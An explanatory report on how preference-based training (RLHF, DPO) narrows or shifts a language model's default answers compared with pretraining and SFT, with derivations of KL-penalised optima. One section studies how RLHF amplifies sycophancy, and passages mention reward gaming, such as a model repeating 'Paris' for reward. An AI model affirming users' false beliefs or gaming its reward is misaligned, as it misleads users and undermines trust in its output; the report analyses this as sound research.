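# How preference-based training changes a language model's default answers, compared with pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

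## Three ways of training and what counts as a default answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude in stages. The first stage, pretraining, fits the model to a very large body of text. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. The later stages, together called post-training, include supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model on example prompts with target answers, and preference-based training, in which they train it on judgements about which answers are better.

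A base model and the chatbot made from it will answer the same open question differently. Part of the difference is in form, since a base model may continue with three more questions instead of answering the first. The content can also change, such as which side an answer takes in a dispute, which joke it tells, or which number it picks. These changes raise two questions that are easy to confuse: which answer becomes the usual one, and how far the other answers disappear.

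### An answer is a sample

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until a token comes up that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

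$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer already written. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) defines a language model as an estimate of a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. Each answer is one draw from that distribution.

Suppose someone asks a model many times whether their city should close its centre to private cars. Of the answers, 40% are in favour, 35% weigh both sides without reaching a verdict, and 25% are against. From here on, "default answer" means this whole distribution, not just the most likely answer. It describes what the model tends to output when the prompt names no viewpoint, persona or style. If the user tells the model to argue as a shopkeeper who depends on passing traffic, the distribution will change. How faithfully the model takes up such a viewpoint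 is its steerability. This is separate from its default answer, because a model could favour the closure 95 times in 100 by default and still write an excellent case against it when told to.

Sampling temperature, a software setting outside the trained model, also affects what users see. At temperature $T$, the software raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, lower values shift probability toward the likelier tokens, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely token. If each answer about the cars were a single token, a temperature of 0.5 would turn 40/35/25 into roughly 46/36/18, and a temperature of 2 would turn it into roughly 37/34/29, with the order unchanged in both cases.

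Temperature also cannot undo a very lopsided distribution. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) considered a model whose top option was about a million times as likely as the next (a gap of 14 nats, or natural-log units). They calculated that a 70/30 split would require a temperature near 17, but the model's public interface allows at most 2.

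### Learning from text: pretraining and SFT

One training example in pretraining is a stretch of a document, say a web page or an academic paper. At each position the model outputs its probabilities, and the training procedure looks up the probability of the token that really came next. The loss, which training tries to make small, is the cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

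$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Nobody grades the model's output at this stage. The lower the probability the model gave the real next token, the larger the penalty at that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6.

Most of the text comes from people, but a base model may already have been trained on a good deal of text written in the manner of an assistant. One example is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI that appears in many experiments because its developers published the data and the intermediate versions. Its pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team then trained on 100 billion more tokens, deliberately including instruction data and written-out reasoning to prepare the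 model for post-training.

SFT keeps the loss and changes the data. One example is now a prompt $x$ with a target answer $y$, and only the tokens of the answer count:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as the same objective, except that SFT conditions on a prompt. The model uses the prompt as context but isn't trained to imitate it. For example, *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which documents an open recipe from Amazon, reports that 27.0 of the 44.5 billion tokens in the SFT data counted towards the loss. The rest, such as users' messages and tool output, served as context.

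The source of the target answers in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has changed a great deal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors were hired and wrote answers by hand to some 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later chatbots. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before answering, Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.3 million examples in which other models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, had generated the reasoning and answers. A model trained with SFT may therefore be imitating a few dozen people or other models that already have their own defaults.

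### Learning from judgements: RLHF and DPO

A target answer doesn't show which of its features matter. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives an example in which a user asks for a two-sentence explanation of an algorithm, and there are two correct answers, one two sentences long and the other a page long. An SFT example can show the short answer, while a preference example contains both and labels the short one as better. The label only compares these two answers, so the long one is still correct and there may be other good answers.

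Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such labels in two steps. Ouyang and colleagues had their model write between four and nine answers to a prompt and asked contractors to rank them, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. Raters often disagree; these ones agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The usual way to handle this is the Bradley-Terry model, which treats a preference as a matter of chance:

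$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Every answer has a score $r$, and the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to assign scores that make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. Its loss on each pair is $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected.

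In the second step there is no target text at all. The language model receives a prompt and writes its own answer, and the reward model returns one number for the whole of it. An algorithm (PPO in the InstructGPT work, often GRPO now) makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less so. The objective, to be maximised this time, is reward minus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

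The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers that the model in training writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the model in training gives higher probability to answers that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized, so a small $\beta$ means strong preference pressure. (Some papers use the inverse of $\beta$, and this report converts their values.) The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. It is also meant to preserve variety, and how well it can do so is a theoretical question.

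Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, starts from the same objective and does away with both the reward model and the sampling during training. One example is a prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big), \qquad s(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

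averaged over all pairs. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with $s$ as a substitute for the score: $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much likelier the answer has become since the reference model. Each update pushes towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, and pushes hardest on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round.

A smaller $\beta$ requires a larger change in the model's odds to represent the same preference. To represent a 73% preference, the model has to multiply the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one by 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. These are odds between whole answers, so even the larger change is modest at each token when spread over a few hundred tokens.

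In the original DPO recipe, the SFT model writes both answers and people pick the better one, though Rafailov and colleagues already expected developers to reuse existing datasets. Olmo 3's training pairs are less closely tied to anyone's preference. For its reasoning version, Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen answer from a model with 32 billion parameters (Qwen3 32B) and the rejected one from a much smaller model (Qwen3 0.6B), assuming the larger model's answer was better without comparing the two. For the version that answers directly, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists three kinds of data: 125,000 pairs in which the stronger model's answer is likewise assumed better, 125,000 that GPT-4.1 judged, and 10,000 from longer conversations.

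### One stage among several

Preference-based training is thus one stage in a sequence, and the finished chatbot is the product of the whole sequence. Many sequences now include reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines as replacing the learned reward model with a rule-based verifier. The reward then depends on whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests, not on human preferences.

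In practice, these categories overlap. Olmo 3 goes through SFT, DPO and then a reinforcement learning stage that its developers classify as using verifiable rewards. That label is accurate for mathematics and code. For open-ended chat, however, another language model scores the answer from 0 to 1. This score is a judgement of quality, so that part of the stage is effectively preference-based training. The stage also drops the KL penalty.

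Other developers use different sequences of stages. Rufus-Air has eight, starting with SFT, followed by six rounds of reinforcement learning for particular skills, and ending with RLHF. Chang and colleagues put RLHF last to keep the model's exposure to a learned reward as brief as possible, because that kind of reward is the easiest to game. They used human feedback only indirectly, taking 75,815 prompts from a public dataset of human preferences but ignoring its labels and scoring the answers with an openly available reward model. For its V4 models, DeepSeek trains separate specialists with SFT and reinforcement learning, then merges them by on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and is trained to match its teachers' probabilities on them. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work.

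Comparing a base model with the released chatbot measures the combined effect of all the training stages between them. To attribute a change to preference-based training, a researcher needs the versions saved just before and just after that stage, or training runs that differ only in that stage. It also helps to check what a paper means by "base model", since some papers use the term for whatever model their own training run started from, even if that model had already been through SFT.

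### Moving and narrowing

The favoured answer can move, and the distribution can narrow. The invented model with views on city traffic shows how either can happen without the other:

| | In favour | No verdict | Against | Chance that two answers agree | TV distance from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% | 34.5% | 0 |
| Moved | 25% | 35% | 40% | 34.5% | 0.15 |
| Narrowed | 90% | 7% | 3% | 81.6% | 0.50 |
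| Moved and narrowed | 7% | 90% | 3% | 81.6% | 0.55 |

The moved model now favours the other side, but its answers are exactly as varied as before. The narrowed model's most common answer is the same as at the start, so a user who asks once will probably notice nothing. Only someone who asks many times, or who collects the answers many users got, will see that the case against has almost disappeared. Researchers use the term mode collapse when a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few answers although others are as good. Real models can move and narrow at the same time. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a small Gemma base model choosing among thirty numbers favoured 17, with a probability of 0.178, and its tuned version gave 15 with a probability of 0.993.

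### How researchers measure the change

For contested questions, the most direct measure is the share of answers that support, oppose or stay neutral. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics and sampled five answers per question at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-4o gave each answer a probability for each of the three stances, and the researchers averaged these by topic. Two of them checked 100 cases by hand and agreed with GPT-4o in 92%. A shift in the shares shows that the model's favoured stance has moved, and shares close to 0 or 1 show narrowing. But an average over a topic can hide narrowing on single questions, because a model that always supports one proposal and always opposes the next looks evenly split.

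Semantic diversity is measured separately for each prompt and needs no list of possible stances. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew 16 answers to each prompt and turned each into a vector with a sentence-embedding model, which places texts of similar meaning close together. They then averaged the cosine distance over all pairs, where 0 means that all 16 answers mean the same thing. They measured variety of wording separately, because a model can phrase the same idea in many ways. Embeddings are less reliable for contested questions, because answers for and against the car ban share a topic and most of their vocabulary, so their vectors can be close together. Karouzos and colleagues also ran a classifier that detects whether two answers contradict each other. They sampled from all the models at a temperature of 0.6, although the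 base model's recommended setting is 1.0. If the temperatures had differed, part of any difference in variety would have come from the sampling settings.

Total variation (TV) distance compares two whole distributions. For shares $p$ and $q$ of a fixed set of answers, *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) gives it as

$$\text{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_o |p(o) - q(o)|$$

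where the sum runs over the possible answers $o$. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common, and it equals the share of answers that would have to change to turn one into the other. The two distributions can be the same model before and after training, or a model and a target, such as the results of an opinion survey. TV distance registers moving and narrowing alike, and the table shows how little it separates them: 0.50 for the model that kept its favourite and 0.55 for the one that did not.

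The figure also depends on what counts as an answer. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) compares two pieces of serving software running the same model and finds a TV distance of 0.586 between their outputs at a length of 500 tokens. If each exact wording counts as a separate answer, tiny differences at each token add up to a large distance, even between two copies of one model. Sorting the answers into a few categories first keeps these differences from obscuring the ones that matter to a reader.

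## What each training objective asks for, in theory

Every training objective has an optimum, a distribution over answers that no further training on that objective could improve. Pretraining, SFT and preference-based training have different optima, which can be found with a little algebra. The running example is a prompt with two possible answers, A and B, on which people split 55 to 45 in favour of A.

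### Cross-entropy copies the proportions in the data

Suppose the prompt occurs many times in the pretraining text, followed by A in 55% of cases and by B in 45%. If the model gives A the probability $q$, its average loss is

$$L(q) = -0.55\,\log q - 0.45\,\log(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest at $q = 0.55$, where it is 0.69. It rises to 1.02 at $q = 0.88$ and to 2.08 at $q = 0.99$, because a model that gives A 99% has a large loss every time the text continues with B. For any number of answers, the average loss is lowest when the model matches the data, because cross-entropy is a constant (the entropy of the data) plus the KL divergence between the data and the model, which is zero only when the two match.

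A model that perfectly met the pretraining objective would reproduce the proportions in its training text. Because these are proportions of text rather than people, a group that writes a lot counts for more than one that writes little. Developers don't always want a faithful copy. Korbak points out that the objective encourages a model to imitate whatever the text contains, including insults and falsehoods. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about it but should not assert it in half of its answers.

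SFT uses the same loss and so has the same kind of optimum, but the result depends on how many answers the dataset has for each prompt. If 100 people answer one prompt, 55 with A and 45 with B, the optimum is again 55/45. If the dataset has only one answer, A, the loss is $-\log q$, which is smallest at $q = 1$, so the optimum is 100/0 even though nobody judged B to be worse.

Real SFT datasets fall between these cases, since they often have one target per prompt but many similar prompts. If the targets for a family of similar questions split 55/45 between two answers, a model that treats the questions as alike will end up near 55/45 on a new one, while a model that memorises each question separately will reach 100/0 in favour of the target it saw for each. The loss formula allows either result, and which one occurs depends on the model, the data and the number of passes over the data.

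Developers also run SFT on answers that a model wrote and a filter selected. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes SFT on samples from a distribution as maximum-likelihood training towards that distribution, and treats filtering for high reward as a rough way to produce such samples. SFT still trains the model to match the proportions in its data, which are now the proportions after filtering. If the filter keeps every A and half of the B's, a 55/45 split becomes 71/29 before training begins.

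### The optimum of reward with a KL penalty

Written as a sum over the answers to a single prompt, the RLHF objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[\,r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

To find its maximum, define a candidate distribution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

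where $Z$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Put this in place of $r(y)$ in the objective, and the reference model cancels:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Its probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO from this formula, so DPO has the same optimum if the Bradley-Terry model holds and the preference data are plentiful.

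The last equation also shows that maximising reward with a KL penalty is a form of distribution matching, because training moves the model towards $\pi^*$. If $\pi^*$ puts nearly all its probability on one answer, a model that has collapsed onto that answer has solved the problem correctly. GX-Chen and colleagues' main thesis is that the loss of variety follows from the objective, so better optimisation would not prevent it.

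For any two answers, $Z$ drops out of the comparison:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\beta}\right)$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a share $p$ of raters prefer A to B, an accurate reward model scores A higher than B by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The second factor then becomes $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$, which is the raters' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. This exponent, which cross-entropy lacks, causes most of the effects described below.

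### How a small majority becomes a near-certain answer

If a reference model gives A and B equal probability and 55% of raters prefer A, the raters' odds for A are 1.22 to 1. At β = 0.1, the optimal model's odds are the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β = 10, or 7.4 to 1, so it answers A about 88% of the time. If 80% of raters prefer A, odds of 4 to 1 become about a million to one, and the model answers A 99.9999% of the time. The 80% example comes from *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), which puts the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so the exponent is usually between 10 and 100.

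| Raters who prefer A | Optimal share of A at β = 1 | at β = 0.1 | at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The column for β = 1 matches the raters' own shares. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that the match is exact only at β = 1, and only if the reference model gives both answers equal probability. With no penalty, a 51% majority makes the model answer A every time. They call the extreme case, in which the minority's preference has virtually no effect on the model's answers, preference collapse. Their argument holds even when the reward model records human preferences perfectly.

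The result is similar with more than two answers. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If each option's reward is the logarithm of its share and the reference model gives all four options equal probability, then at β = 0.1 the optimal model recommends a higher minimum wage in more than 99.99% of its answers, and education and job training in about one in 25,000.

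They also apply the argument to wording. A writer with almost no preference between two synonyms will use each about half the time, but they argue that the optimal RLHF model would use one of them nearly always. The table shows that, for a slight preference, this requires a small β. A 51 to 49 preference becomes 98 to 2 at β = 0.01 but only 60 to 40 at β = 0.1. If the writer has no preference, the reference model's proportions stay the same.

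An uneven reference model changes the result, sometimes a great deal. Suppose the reference model answers B in 90% of cases, while 55% of raters prefer A. The optimal model then answers A in only 12% of cases at β = 1, 45% at β = 0.1, and practically 100% at β = 0.01. The most likely answer changes from B to A at β ≈ 0.09, where the reward gap divided by β equals the reference model's log odds of B over A. Lowering β therefore first makes the answers more varied, from a 90/10 split to a nearly even one, and then narrows them around A.

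GX-Chen and colleagues checked this rule in a small simulation with two good answers. One had a reward of 0.75, and the other had a reward of 1.0 but was less likely under the reference model. The rule predicts that the favoured answer changes at β ≈ 0.132, and in the simulation it changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

A reference model rarely gives two answers of realistic length equal probability. When Xiao and colleagues drew two answers per prompt from Llama-2-7B and compared their probabilities, the model typically gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability. The reward model's preferences between the same answers were much closer to even. Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length cause the imbalance, since every additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one. Before preference training, one text may therefore be far more probable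 than another even when the model has no lean on the question itself.

This assumes that the data record the 55/45 split, but many preference datasets have only one label for each pair of answers. If A won the only comparison, the DPO loss on that pair keeps falling as A's lead grows, and it approaches its minimum only as the split approaches 100/0, whatever the value of β. As with a single SFT target, only similar examples with the opposite label can keep the model from moving toward that extreme.

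Whether amplification is harmful depends on why raters disagree. Slocum and colleagues cite a disagreement rate of 37% in HH-RLHF, a widely used public preference dataset, and note that much of it may be random error. Amplifying the majority removes noise if B's votes came from tired or careless raters, but it removes a real minority view if those raters actually preferred B. A label that records only "A is better" doesn't distinguish between these cases.

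Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two separately weighted parts, one that rewards variety and one that keeps the model close to the reference. In theory, a suitable setting restores the raters' proportions. In their experiments, quality began to fall when they rewarded variety that strongly, and an intermediate setting gave the best results. Xiao and colleagues had a more severe problem when they first replaced the KL penalty with a reward for variety alone. The perplexity of a small model's output (roughly, how improbable its text is token by token) rose to 2,343, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Because most strings of tokens are nonsense, which reward models can't score reliably, Xiao and colleagues had to use the reference model again to distinguish language from nonsense.

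### When two answers score the same

Two answers get the same reward when raters have no preference between them, or when an automatic check rewards every correct solution equally. The exponential factor is then 1, so the optimal model keeps the reference model's ratio between the two answers. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that this holds at every β. If the reference model solves a problem by one correct method nine times as often as by another, the optimal model does too, even when the penalty is so weak that wrong answers disappear.

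When rewards differ, a small gap is enough to cause collapse. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two otherwise equal answers more than $10^{43}$ times as likely. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving β, and β values don't carry over between papers with different reward scales.

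To test the diagnosis, they changed the target by raising the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely gives, just enough to make all good answers equally likely at the optimum. This increased variety in language models and in models that design molecules, without reducing quality. If poor optimisation had caused the problem, changing the target should not have fixed it.

An optimum is an end point, and the route that training takes can matter as well. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, by Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), analyses the route in an idealised model that picks one of several outcomes and receives a reward, with no KL penalty. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward, then under small gradient steps

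$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i\,a_i - p_j\,a_j$$

Each outcome's update is proportional to its current probability. Two equally good outcomes have equal advantages, so the more likely one gets a larger boost, which makes it even more likely and its next boost larger still. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto a few outcomes is unavoidable, even when all the outcomes are equally good.

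The size of this effect depends on how much probability the model still gives to bad answers. Suppose training starts with A at 30%, B at 20% and a third answer, C, at 50%. A and B earn a reward of 1 and C earns nothing. By the time C has fallen to 1%, the equation puts A at 82% and B at 17%. The ratio of A to B has risen from 1.5 to almost 5, although both earn the same reward. The advantage of both good answers equals C's remaining share, so this drift is fastest early in training, while C is still common, and would stop if C were gone.

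Sinha and colleagues write that their equation holds with or without KL regularisation so long as the objective remains expected reward. This condition matters because a KL penalty changes the objective and pulls the ratio of A to B back towards the reference model's. They say later that the penalty opposes the collapse and needs careful tuning. The two analyses are compatible. Without a penalty, every mixture of A and B earns the same reward, so only the path training takes determines the final mixture. With a penalty, the optimum restores the original ratio, if training reaches it. Some models are trained without a penalty in practice, as in the last training stage of Olmo 3.

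### Raters prefer familiar text

Ties may also be rarer in the data than they look. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters lean towards text that is familiar and predictable, even between answers of equal merit. They draw on psychology for this, including the mere-exposure effect (people come to like what they have met often) and findings that text which is easy to process seems truer and better. They call the lean typicality bias. To model it, they use the reference model's own log-probability as a measure of how typical a text is, and add it to the reward:

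$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

They also include a noise term that depends only on the prompt and so has no effect on the optimum. The weight α expresses how much raters care about typicality. Substituting this reward into the closed-form optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

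Among answers of equal true merit, typicality bias raises the reference distribution to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$, which has the same effect as sampling whole answers from the reference model at a low temperature. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, so two equally good jokes that the reference model produces in a ratio of 60 to 40 end up at 94 to 6. Variety falls, but the reference model's most likely answer remains the most likely, whereas majority preference can change which answer that is.

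To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They collected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. Within these pairs, the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 when they measured typicality with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, and 0.65 ± 0.07 with the base version of GLM 4.5. Estimates this large would be extremely unlikely if α were zero.

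This dataset therefore supports the direction of the effect well, but the strength is less certain. The derivation uses the log-probability of a whole answer, while Zhang and colleagues estimated α on per-token log-likelihoods. If those are averages over the answer, a weight of 0.57 on the average token of a 200-token answer is a weight of only about 0.003 on the answer's total log-probability. At β = 0.1 the exponent would then be about 1.03 instead of 6.7, and the two jokes would stay at 60 to 40. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A clearer or better organised answer may be likelier under a base model, and raters who reward clarity aren't showing a bias. Typicality bias is a plausible tie-breaker, but this test doesn't establish its size. Zhang and colleagues' proposed remedy, prompting a model for several answers with their probabilities, doesn't depend on the exact value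 of α.

### From single answers to kinds of answers

So far A and B have been single texts, but in practice a default is a kind of answer, such as "supports the ban" or "agrees with the user", that covers thousands of different texts. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what the closed-form optimum implies for kinds of answers. They study sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when they are false, which is best known from a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

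Let $g(y)$ be any property of an answer, for instance 1 if it endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Their first theorem gives the change in the average of $g$ from the reference model to the optimum:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\right)$$

The property becomes more common exactly when, among the reference model's own answers, it goes together with a high value of $e^{r/\beta}$. For a yes-or-no property this simplifies. Let $p$ be the share of agreeing answers under the reference model, $m_1$ the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers, and $m_0$ its average over the rest. The share of agreeing answers then changes by

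$$\frac{1}{Z}\;p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

RLHF amplifies agreement if and only if $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. If the reference model nearly always corrects the user, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero, so RLHF amplifies agreement only slightly unless the gap between $m_1$ and $m_0$ is very large.

A second theorem covers weak pressure (large β). In this case, agreement grows if the average reward for agreeing answers is higher than for corrections, and shrinks if it is lower.

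Average reward scores can mislead when β is small, because the exponential then gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring answers. Suppose the reference model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time. Corrections all score 1.0. Nine in ten agreeing answers score 0.5, and the tenth is especially charming and scores 1.5, so agreement averages only 0.6. At β = 1, the optimal model agrees 15% of the time, less than the reference model. With the same reward model and raters but β = 0.1, it agrees 79% of the time, nearly always in the charming way. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur, and their measurements of reward scores show that the highest scores are distributed differently for agreeing and correcting answers.

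Optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward but doesn't create one. Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to the comparisons from which the reward is learned. If raters tend to favour answers that affirm the user's view, the learned reward will too. In their experiments, rewards favoured agreement on a substantial fraction of prompts, and the gap in reward predicted which way the model drifted. A similar result holds without any training, when software draws several answers from the reference model and returns the highest-scoring one.

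The first theorem also applies to behaviors other than sycophancy. If $g$ marks answers that decline to take sides, the same formula gives the condition under which preference-based training makes neutral answers more common. The reference model must already produce some neutral answers, and those answers must score well. If β is small, it is enough for the best of them to score well.

### What the KL penalty can and cannot preserve

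Some researchers credit the KL penalty with preventing mode collapse, whereas the other analyses conclude that the penalty leads to it. Rafailov and colleagues write that the penalty keeps a model's output varied and stops the model from collapsing onto single high-reward answers. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) prove that every option keeps a probability above zero under the penalty, and they take this as protection against mode collapse.

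*RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, an essay based on a 2022 paper by Korbak, Perez and Buckley, makes the fullest case for the penalty. It argues that without a penalty, the optimal model produces only the highest-scoring text, no matter how good the reward is. In one experiment the essay cites, researchers rewarded a model for any text containing "Paris", and it ended up repeating the word over and over, although a single mention earned full reward. With the penalty, the optimum has the form of Bayes' theorem. The reference model is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the evidence, and the optimal model is the posterior, which keeps the reference model's fluency and diversity.

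Since $\exp(r/\beta)$ is never zero, any answer that was possible under the reference model remains possible. But when β is small, the reward acts as very strong evidence, and the posterior can heavily favor one answer. In the case where 80% of raters prefer A and β is 0.1, answer B has a probability of about one in a million, so it would take roughly 700,000 samples to have an even chance of seeing it once. With a 55% majority at the same β, B has a probability of 12%, and a sample of 16 answers will include it about 87% of the time.

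The KL penalty does little to protect a minority answer because it stays small even when the model drops that answer entirely. A model that starts with equal probability on answers A and B and then drops B reaches a KL divergence of only $\log 2$, or 0.69. At β = 0.1, this subtracts 0.069 units of reward. If 80% of raters prefer A, dropping B raises the average reward by 0.69, ten times the penalty. The penalty becomes large when a model moves to text that the reference model would almost never write, so it prevents gibberish, or repetitions of "Paris", much better than it preserves a minority answer.

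Replacing the KL divergence with another measure doesn't remove the problem. Xiao and colleagues show that the reference model's bias carries over under a family of alternatives. GX-Chen and colleagues find that even with the reversed form of the KL divergence, which is reputed to preserve variety, the optimal model can still put most of its probability on a few answers.

One reply to the essay questions whether variety is worth protecting. It argues that a model should usually give the answer that looks best given its beliefs, and that developers who want ten different answers should include variety in the reward. This is persuasive for questions with a known answer, but less so for contested questions or requests for a joke, where "best" may mean only that slightly more raters liked the answer.

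### How far actual training gets

Each optimum assumes a model that can represent any distribution for each prompt separately, a reward model that is right about all possible answers, and training that runs to convergence. None of these assumptions holds exactly. All prompts share one set of parameters, so a change made for one prompt also affects answers to others, and reward models are least reliable on answers unlike those raters compared.

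Training also usually stops early. A commenter on the Bayesian essay observed that developers at the time optimised their models only a small amount, so the exact form of the penalty mattered little. Xiao and colleagues argue that early stopping reduces the bias but can't remove it, because the model is still moving towards the same target. Their own training runs also ended short of the optimum. They designed a variant of RLHF that would, in theory, match the reward model's preferences perfectly on all reasonably likely answers. On Llama-2-7B, it lowered the divergence from those preferences from 2.23 under standard RLHF to 1.57, a 29% improvement, but the theoretical value for the answers it covers is zero.

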